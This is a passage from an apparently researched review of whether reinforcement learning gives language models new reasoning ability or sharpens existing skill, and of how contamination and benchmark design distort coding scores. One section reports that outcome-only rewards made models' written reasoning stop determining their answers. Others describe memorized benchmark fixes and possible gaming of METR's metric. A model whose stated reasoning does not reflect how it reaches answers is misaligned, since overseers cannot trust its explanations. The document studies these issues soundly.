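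| Training and prompt | Q problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, examples in the prompt | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with examples, later withdrawn | 26.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to write valid Q, and 89% of its programs were valid. With examples, slightly fewer programs were valid but many more were correct. Agashe and colleagues also tried the method on five kinds of puzzle with two small models, and it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all ten combinations. With a different training algorithm, the method made results worse on two of the five puzzles.

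Such help can reintroduce human knowledge, most directly through worked examples. The Q examples were 50 verified programs, and another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the reasoning for the puzzle examples. But copying can't explain the whole result, because the model had to solve different problems without seeing the examples, and the examples had hardly helped without training. The model seems to have learned how the language works from the examples and how to use it from practice.

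A sequence of easier tasks requires less human input than worked solutions do, mainly someone's judgement about which tasks are related. Partial credit is based on how many tests the model passed and doesn't show it how to pass the others, although someone still has to write the tests or a program that generates them. This difference matters a lot for whether models can go beyond people, because no one can write a worked solution to a problem that no one can solve, but there may still be easier versions of the problem and tests that measure partial progress.

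### Changing one stage of training at a time

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem has a hidden diagram of which quantities depend on which, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations. A computer checked every step of an answer against the diagram and counted the answer as correct only if all the steps were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

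Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. As sharpening predicts, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on new problems in that range, whichever problems the model practised on. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14, which the starting model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too far beyond the model's ability.

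The same algorithm therefore produced sharpening or a real extension, depending on the problems. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the studies conflict, because earlier tests that found only sharpening used mathematics and code that pretraining already covered well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base model in Yue and colleagues' test on AIME 2024 had room to improve, with seven of the 30 problems unsolved, and its trained version still solved fewer than the base model. The practice problems may have been at the wrong difficulty, but that test doesn't show whether they were.

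A second experiment varied the share of pretraining problems that used a particular setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The arithmetic was the same in every setting. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve problems in that setting, even though half the practice problems used it. When the share was 1% and consisted only of simple two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations.

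Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, which means continuing next-token prediction on a narrower set of texts before reinforcement learning starts. With the same amount of computing, a mixture of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. The best mixture for problems like those in the practice set was mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning, and for harder problems it was the reverse. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another four or five points when the model had one attempt at each problem. The steps were easy to check because each problem had a hidden diagram to compare them with, which programming projects lack.

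### New combinations and new methods

In all these experiments, the model already had most of the parts it needed. Evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an entirely new method is much weaker. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

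Models that had learned only one method got better at it but never discovered the other, and they levelled off at about 50% to 60% on longer problems, however long they trained. A model that had learned both but picked between them at random quickly rose above 95%, because it learned from the reward which method suited each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. The model was small and had eight attempts per problem, so a larger one might search more widely. But undoing the operations in reverse order is a fairly simple idea, and the models would have earned more reward by using it.

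*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a similar limit in a second set of tasks, where the model wrote programs to predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygonal container. The model trained separately on rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and other complications. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the special cases in which the ball repeats its path exactly, which require a different approach.

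In mathematics, models struggled even to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on two skills practised separately but still failed problems that needed both. They also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that programs are easier to combine because a model can put one module next to another, while a mathematical solution may need a new idea to connect the parts. If so, that is encouraging for AI programmers, since much software consists of familiar parts in new arrangements.

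But the tasks are tiny compared with software work. The strings had three to ten letters, the factories needed only a few machines, and a computer could check every answer immediately. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might discover more. The researchers also usually made sure the model knew the parts before asking it to combine them. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach both the parts and the combinations without that first stage. In a large codebase, a model often has to find out which parts exist before it can combine them.

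## What changes in a model's answers after reinforcement learning

Pass@k comparisons show that base models often catch up with their trained versions after enough attempts. They don't show which changes in the answers make the trained versions better on the first attempt. To find out, several groups have changed one thing about how a base model writes its answers and measured how much of the trained model's advantage it gains.

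### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a series of such tests on a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems of 2022 to 2025. After training, the model also consistently opened its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", wrote twice as much, and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

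In the main test, the base model and the trained model are given the same unfinished answer, and a program compares the token each ranks as most likely to come next. If the two agree, the base model writes the next token in its usual, partly random way. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's choice, and the base model continues from there. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

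One of the problems asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 solutions and another of 51. The base model could factorise the equation but never checked whether the families overlapped, and it got the problem wrong in all 16 attempts. In one of the mixed answers, after the total had come to 118, the base model's next choice was a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check, found that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117.

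In the answers that solved problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens made ordinary changes to the wording, and it isn't clear how many of those changes mattered.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, describes similar token swaps in both directions between a 32-billion-parameter base model and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. For one trained version, inserting an average of 38 of its tokens into each of the base model's answers raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%, although the substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable. With a stronger version, trained with DAPO, it took about 280 swaps to raise the base model to the trained model's accuracy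 and about 170 to lower the trained model to the base model's. At the positions where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

### The first word

Every mixed answer in the AIME test began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with that word and gave it no other help.

| How the base model answers | Solved on one attempt | Share of the gain |
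|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% | none |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begins with "Alright", then uses its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |

The third row shows that some of the benefit comes from choosing less randomly at difficult points, but more comes from the particular choices the trained model makes.

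In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found an opening with a much larger effect. They made Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, start every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. The probability of the model starting this way on its own rose from 14% to 65% after reinforcement learning.

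Starting an answer with "Okay" works because of where the word appears in Olmo's training data. In the data for mid-training, a later stage of next-token prediction, it opens 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this data and repeated mid-training. When answers started with "Chicken", a model trained on the unedited data had 2.4% accuracy, and it responded to one factorisation problem by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data had 37.2% accuracy.

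This is strong evidence that a base model can have a way of reasoning it seldom uses. It is weaker evidence about what models can learn from human writing, because Olmo had already imitated many machine-written examples of reasoning. The effect varies between models. Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and on AIME the single word recovered only about a third of the Qwen model's gain.

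Good openings may also help to explain why some models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random, as Rulin Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards*. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, add that rewards negatively correlated with correctness could also help. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the usual training methods favour what a model already does, so they can still strengthen its existing habits. If one of those habits is a good way to begin an answer, accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues, who include Shao, similarly describe the random-reward result as training that promotes behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining.

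Researchers who report a gain on such a model therefore need to compare it with a run that uses random rewards. Strengthening common habits is a much less plausible explanation for the Manufactoria result, because the researchers in that study had found no correct programs before training.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, it might be possible to get the same result by choosing more carefully among the answers the base model already finds likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes a complete answer x, power sampling aims to produce each answer with probability proportional to

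p(x)^α

where α is greater than 1, and usually 4 in their tests.

Power sampling differs from making each token less random because it takes account of where each choice of token leads. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and the other two begin with B and have 30% each. With α at 4, power sampling produces the first answer 61% of the time. Applying the same power to one token at a time produces it only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token.

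No computer could work out these probabilities for every possible answer, so Karan and Du's algorithm approximates them. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer from a random point and tends to keep the version that is more probable under the base model. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary answering, though a later version, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), is up to ten times faster.

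Power sampling raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. But that training used only mathematics, so the programming result doesn't show that power sampling can replace reinforcement learning on code. Simply making the choice of each token less random produced most of the improvement, reaching 69.0% on MATH500 and 51.2% on HumanEval.

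Talwar and colleagues found that practical versions of power sampling don't come close to sampling from the intended distribution. In effect, they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. A much simpler procedure, which generated 16 answers at once and regularly replaced them with copies of the four most probable, scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for one of the power samplers. When the researchers trained a base model to match the intended distribution more closely, its answers became uselessly short, because a short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one.

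These results also suggest that a small gain in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that training added new abilities. Mild sharpening of an instruction-tuned model raised the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts, presumably by making good but rare answers common enough to turn up.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on the harder AIME problems. Its accuracy on the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 was 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, it reached 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. Power sampling also made the model repeat itself and fail to finish more often.

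This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only strengthens whatever the base model finds most likely. On hard problems the most likely answers are usually wrong, so a model needs a reward or other outside information to favour the rare correct ones. It doesn't rule out sharpening in the broader sense, though, because the base model may already have been able to produce those correct answers.

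### When to check

In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues described four useful habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Expert humans and strong language models both use these habits, and at least checking and backtracking appear in base models before any reinforcement learning. If the habits are already there, reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use them.

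Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea inside the models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types by the internal activity that accompanied them. For each type, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its internal activity. They then let the base model write the answer and used the trained model's internal activity to decide when to steer it and towards which type.

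Steering the base model this way on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of about 76% of the gain on three sets of mathematics problems for four models trained directly by reinforcement learning. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model, it recovered only 11%. Choosing the type of reasoning at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two reinforcement-trained models the researchers checked, so it matters which type the base model uses at a given point.

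The contrast fits the earlier finding that distillation brings in methods a small model lacks. But Venhoff and colleagues tuned the steering vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what the trained model learned. They also acknowledge that their method may be worse at capturing what distilled models learn. Their 32-billion-parameter model recovered 94% of the gain on school problems but only 60% on MATH500, so more of the gain on harder problems remains unexplained.

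Later tests support the idea that timing matters, but suggest it isn't the whole difference between the base and trained models. Zhang and colleagues wrote simple rules that made the base model insert "Wait" in places like those where the trained model uses it. One rule reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, and another, used after an "Alright" opening, reduced it to 0.3%. A pause helps when there is an overlap to check, but it can disrupt an answer that was going well.

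The researchers could also predict where the models would differ most, using only the base model's uncertainty. Their predictor found 90% of these places, and more than half of the places it flagged were correct. So the base model's uncertainty is a good signal of where the difficult decisions are, but the model still lacks the right choice at those points, which may be to check, to continue or to use a different number. This is a more specific version of the earlier argument that imitation can teach a model how to check without teaching it when to check.

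### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

A model that writes more phrases about checking its work after reinforcement learning may not be getting better answers from the checking. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. They then cut its reasoning short at successive points and measured how likely it was to give the same answer. If the same answer is just as likely after almost all the reasoning is removed, it doesn't depend on the removed reasoning.

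During training, the model's dependence on its written reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. The researchers also gave the reasoning to another model, with and without the question, to see whether it reached the same answer both ways. On 17 tasks it did so less often after training, which suggests that the reasoning had become vaguer or less complete. Where both measures ended very low, training the model to answer without written reasoning worked about as well, so the original model had apparently learned to solve those puzzles without the steps it wrote down.

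On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, however, the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues could also strengthen this dependence by having the model imitate a few good examples first, or by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer. So the problem comes from rewarding the outcome alone, and developers can correct it.

These were small models solving puzzles that often didn't need written working. In the AIME tests, changing a few tokens in the working changed the answers, so the working mattered there. Still, a plausible explanation of a program isn't reliable evidence of what a coding model has learned. Developers need to change the explanation and see whether the program changes too.

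### What a few decisions are worth

The number of tokens changed in the swaps is a poor measure of the skill that reinforcement learning adds. The base model wrote 96% of each mixed answer, and in the larger Qwen model, most of the tokens taken from the trained model were already among those the base model rated most likely. But if a grandmaster chose two of a club player's 50 moves and the player won, the grandmaster would also have changed only 4% of the moves, and knowing which two to change and what to play instead takes a grandmaster's knowledge of chess. In the AIME test, the trained model likewise had to read the whole answer as it developed and supply a choice that suited it.

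The right answer can also be hard to find even when the right token is among the model's top three. If an answer needed 38 particular choices from three options each, there would be about 10¹⁸ combinations. The real task is far easier because many combinations lead to a correct answer. The base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, about the same as the trained model's 61.4%. So on these problems there is little sign that training added solutions the base model couldn't reach, but good evidence that it made the model much better at choosing among the solutions it could already reach.

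The mixture did better than either model, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts. Chance is unlikely to explain its lead over the trained model, though it could explain the lead over the base model. Generating 92% of the answers entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model solved only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within an answer. The mixture's answers were also more varied than the trained model's. So it seems possible to keep most of the better decisions without losing so much variety, although this method must run both models at every step.

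Better decisions of this kind could matter a lot in programming. Someone who can write a test, read a log and undo a bad change, but rarely notices when to do so, is not a good engineer. Learning when to do these things would make them more capable, even if they learned no new actions. Many attempts and a good set of tests can make up for poor judgement, but an engineer changing a live system usually gets one attempt and often has to decide what to test.

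## Why copied human skill makes ability hard to measure

Employers usually test programmers to predict how well they will handle the company's own code. They rely on the test because people who do well on it tend to do well on the job. With a language model, this inference can fail in both directions. The model may do good work without the ability a person would need to do it, or it may have abilities that its work doesn't show.

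### Good work without the ability behind it

Suppose one job applicant in five can find their way around an unfamiliar codebase. If 80% of those applicants pass an employer's test and only 10% of the others do, two-thirds of those who pass have the ability. Now suppose everyone has practised on so many similar tests that 80% pass whether or not they have the ability. Only a fifth of those who pass then have it, the same share as among all the applicants. The scores still accurately record what each applicant did on the test, but the employer can no longer use them to judge who can find their way around an unfamiliar codebase.

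Benson-Tilsen separates general intelligence, which is roughly how much someone can achieve across many fields for the resources they use, from the performance it produces. A system can perform well without general intelligence, as a board-game program does through something like brute-force search, but such performance is usually narrow, so few people mistake it for general intelligence. People perform well partly by working things out and partly by copying others, and in his view anyone who does so also has general intelligence. Broad performance is weaker evidence of general intelligence in language models, because they copy the writing of millions of generally intelligent people and can perform as broadly as those people even if they lack the intelligence behind that writing.

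He accepts that models also have skills they didn't copy. Some come from reinforcement learning, some from reasoning while they answer, and some from pretraining, which teaches them facts about the statistics of text that no person knows. He thinks these skills are less general than human ones. An observer can easily mistake this mix of broad copied skill and narrower original skill for skill that is both broad and original. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they predict what a new tool will do for a model by imagining what it would do for a person.

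Others make much the same point using psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. In people the two go together, because nobody has the time or memory to master a great deal without learning quickly. Models train for much longer and remember far more, so their wide knowledge is much weaker evidence that they learn quickly.

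One reader broadly accepted Benson-Tilsen's account but argued that he underestimates how much of the models' current skill comes from reinforcement learning. The comparisons by Yue and colleagues support Benson-Tilsen, since their base models could already solve most of the problems that the trained versions solved. But another participant doubted that this holds for some important kinds of problem, unless the base model gets an absurdly large number of attempts. He guessed that a base model like GPT-4o's would need far more than a thousand attempts to solve the hardest mathematics problems that GPT-5.1 solves with more than 30,000 tokens of working. The experiments on invented tasks also suggest that reinforcement learning can add more than the small-model comparisons found.

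If the reply is right, more of models' skill comes from trial and error and less from copying, but that wouldn't make test scores much easier to interpret. A model that has become good at contests by practising on thousands of contest problems may still do poorly in an old codebase.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is also easy to overuse. If "copied" covers everything anyone has written and everything that can be made by recombining it, hardly any program is original, including most of those that people write. And blaming a model's failure on a task being too far from its training data explains nothing unless someone said so beforehand. Whether the model reasoned or remembered also matters less to someone who only wants the work done, such as a company that gets the same fix for a routine bug either way. The distinction matters for the superhuman coder (SC) milestone because that covers every coding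 task in AI research, including those unlike anything in public code.

### Ability that doesn't show

A base model can also look less skilled than it is, because it continues a text as the text's author probably would. If a file reads like a beginner's homework, the most accurate continuation is beginner's code with bugs, even if the model could continue an expert's file equally well.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or light training to bring out an ability a model already has. The clearest example so far is the opening word "Okay", without which a tester would have measured little more than half of what Olmo-3-7B could do on MATH-500. Similarly, the chess models that learned from weak players beat those players only when researchers removed most of the randomness from the models' moves.

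Most tests also compare people with base models at tasks the models never trained for. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) instead tested people on the task the models train for. Sixty participants guessed each token in random passages from the web, seeing the right one before they guessed the next. On average they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same data. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

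Picking the single most likely token isn't quite what models train for, because they have to give a probability for every token. Nobody can do that for a vocabulary of 50,000, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues showed people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The probability a person gives the real token y can then be worked out from the ratios:

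h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)], summed over all candidates x

If there were only three candidates, and someone thought the other two were half and a quarter as likely as the real one, the real one would have a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. People again did worse than fairly small models. Estimating the sum from a few candidates introduces some error, but the gap between people and models was much larger than the error the researchers found when they tested the method on models.

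So a model can be a poor programmer and still beat everyone at predicting the next token, the task it trained for, and a bad program from a base model is weak evidence of how much the model has learned. However, the extra knowledge may have nothing to do with programming. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that models may predict tokens better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning. Knowing which surname usually follows a footballer's first name helps with guessing tokens but not with finding bugs. Part of the gap between models and people may also come from the odd way models divide text, because the gap shrank considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted.

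Models that have learned to follow instructions are less likely to imitate a beginner, but they can still fail because they lack information. One experienced programmer says missing information is the best explanation he has for why models seem brilliant at some times and stupid at others. When he describes the problem and explains which approaches have failed and why, a model comes close to his own level or passes it. When he leaves the model to gather this information itself, it usually makes the wrong decisions and gets stuck. Someone replied by asking how much of the achievement was his, since finding the right context is a large part of solving most problems.

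For every elicitation result, we have to ask how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the help it was given. Adding the word "Okay" gives the model no information about any mathematics problem, so the improvement comes entirely from the model. A three-page briefing that rules out the tempting mistakes may contain half the solution. Both can raise a score by the same amount, so we can't learn much about a model's ability from its score unless we know what help it had.

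### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is the simplest way for a model that copies to look more capable than it is. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and because the test rejected correct answers.

Each of the 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, three per problem, to select fair ones. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the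 models or the problems were responsible for the slowdown.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the report didn't mention. In one case, the original fix dealt with three bugs, but the model's instructions mention only one.

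A model that has memorized the original fix can pass these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the bug report. The model's chain of thought included the detail that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Memorization could therefore produce a gain that large, though this doesn't prove that it did.

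OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when told only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the most serious cases for leaks. The audit gives examples of contamination but doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered.

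On the same problem, then, a correct solution that a model works out itself can fail while a memorized one passes. These two errors don't cancel out, because flawed tests lower every model's score to some extent, while memory helps some models more than others. This makes small differences in score very hard to interpret. The *Rufus-Air* team gained 2.2 points from training its agent, which amounts to 11 problems, far fewer than the 82 the auditors found faulty.

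The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the test. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. That removes much of the problem of remembered answers, but a new bug in a project the model knows may still need only a kind of fix it has seen before.

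### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, METR fits

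ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

to each model's results, which gives a horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes. With α at 4.2 and β at 0.6, for example, the horizon is 128 minutes. The same model should complete about 78% of half-hour tasks and 23% of those that take eight and a half hours. The horizon isn't the time a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

The scale rates a task by how long it takes a person, including time spent learning things a model may already know. METR says that models take fewer steps than people, partly because they "need to look up fewer things," and this is one reason they are faster. For example, two tasks might each take a person two hours. In the first, the person spends 90 minutes reading about an unfamiliar library and 30 minutes writing code. In the second, they spend the whole time tracing a fault that nobody has seen before.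 Both tasks count as equally difficult on the scale, but a model that has already learned the library only has to do the last 30 minutes of the first task, while it has to do all of the second.

METR's choice of people to time makes this more likely. They are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who worked on the code every day would often need much less time. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an experienced colleague's work.

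Results on tasks of similar length suggest that something besides length strongly affects whether a model succeeds. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time alone determined how hard a task is for a model, most of these tasks should have had mixed results. Familiarity could explain the pattern, but so could other differences between the tasks, such as how much they depend on a skill the model lacks.

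Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty for models hardly differs between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Looking things up might account for some of this, since a person can spend half an hour finding information that a model learned in training, but these estimates alone can't show whether it does.

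Outside that range, human time predicts the models' results on these tasks well. This is good evidence that the models don't only recite remembered answers, because a model that did would have no particular trouble with long tasks. But the models may still do better on short tasks partly because those tasks are more familiar, since short tasks are probably also the most common ones in public code.

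The link is weaker in other kinds of work. A note by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. It also reports that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a reasonable guide to an engineer's hours, and the note's author says he doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

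The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts at each task, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable timing, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Neither change had much effect on how fast the horizons grow, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

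Training can also raise a model's horizon without any leaked answers. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks of that length, on topics that anyone could look up. A company could have trained its models on similar tasks without meaning to. METR notes that any task a computer can grade can also serve as practice for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, testers would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own practice environments, and such tasks are hard to build. Models do worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

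Longer tasks would need longer human attempts, which are expensive, and work that takes people more than 16 hours is seldom self-contained. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that the original measure will eventually stop being worth maintaining, and that many of its replacements wouldn't use human hours. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design an evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an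 answer that a program can check, so the results fit the idea that models are weaker where reinforcement learning has had little to reward.

### What would separate the explanations

To distinguish copied skill from general ability, a test needs material that the model couldn't have learned beforehand. Keeping the answers secret isn't enough, because a standard method may still solve the problem. Researchers have built several tests for this purpose, using invented languages or subjects removed from the training data. The designers should also say in advance which parts are new and where they expect a model that only copies to fail. Otherwise, any failure can be blamed on unfamiliar material and any success attributed to an overlooked training example. People should take the same test with the same documentation, so that they aren't the only ones who have to look things up.

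The tester also needs a record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's auditors could tell that GPT-5.2 remembered `edit_only` because they read its reasoning, whereas the score showed only a success. A record can also show that a failure was unfair because the model fixed the bug but chose a different function name. But written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer, as Yu and colleagues found, so the tester should also change the task. If the instructions renamed the parameter and the model still wrote `edit_only`, it would clearly be relying on memory.

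A single score also leaves out what the model learned during the test. Benson-Tilsen notes that four-year-olds can learn from very few examples, and a test could measure this ability directly. The tester could give the model 40 small programming tasks that all use an invented library with undocumented rules. If the model fails eight of the first ten and one of the last ten, it has probably learned the rules, but if it fails five of each, it is probably relying on what it already knew. To check that the later tasks weren't simply easier, the tester could put the tasks in a random order and run the test again, erasing the model's notes and context after each one. With its weights frozen, the model couldn't carry anything over from one task to the next, so any improvement that came from learning should disappear.

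## Tests on material missing from the training data

Even tests designed to rule out recall contain some familiar material. An obscure programming language still has loops and sums, and a new puzzle still has objects that move and block each other. To interpret a score, we need to know what knowledge from training the model could use and what tools it had for finding out the rest.

### Languages that hardly anyone uses

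Brainfuck is a programming language with eight single-character commands. A program moves along a row of memory cells, adds one to a cell or subtracts one from it, reads and prints characters, and repeats a group of commands until a cell reaches zero. People write it mostly for fun. About 2,000 projects on GitHub have the Brainfuck tag, compared with about 685,000 for Python.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on Brainfuck and four other esoteric programming languages. In one of them, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. In another, programs read like Shakespeare plays. Models have little public code in these languages to learn from, and companies have little reason to train models on them.

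The 80 problems are ordinary exercises, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. A program must produce exactly the right output for six different inputs. The test compares models' results in obscure languages with their results in Python and has no human baseline. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but none solved more than five in any of the obscure languages when given only the language's documentation and one attempt. Giving them three worked examples hardly helped, and every model scored zero in Whitespace.

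GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 Brainfuck problems with one attempt at each, and three with eight separate attempts. Sharma and Chopra took the small gains from extra attempts as evidence of "a real capability ceiling". When models could see their programs' output and revise the programs for up to five rounds, the best score in any of the languages rose to 11.2%. In early tests of coding agents reported on *EsoLang-Bench*'s website, the best agent scored 13.8% on Brainfuck.

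In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reported much higher scores on the same problems. Their agents could save files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, including every one in Whitespace. Its results in Brainfuck show how much depended on the working conditions:

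| How GPT-5.4 worked | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One answer, from the documentation alone | 2 |
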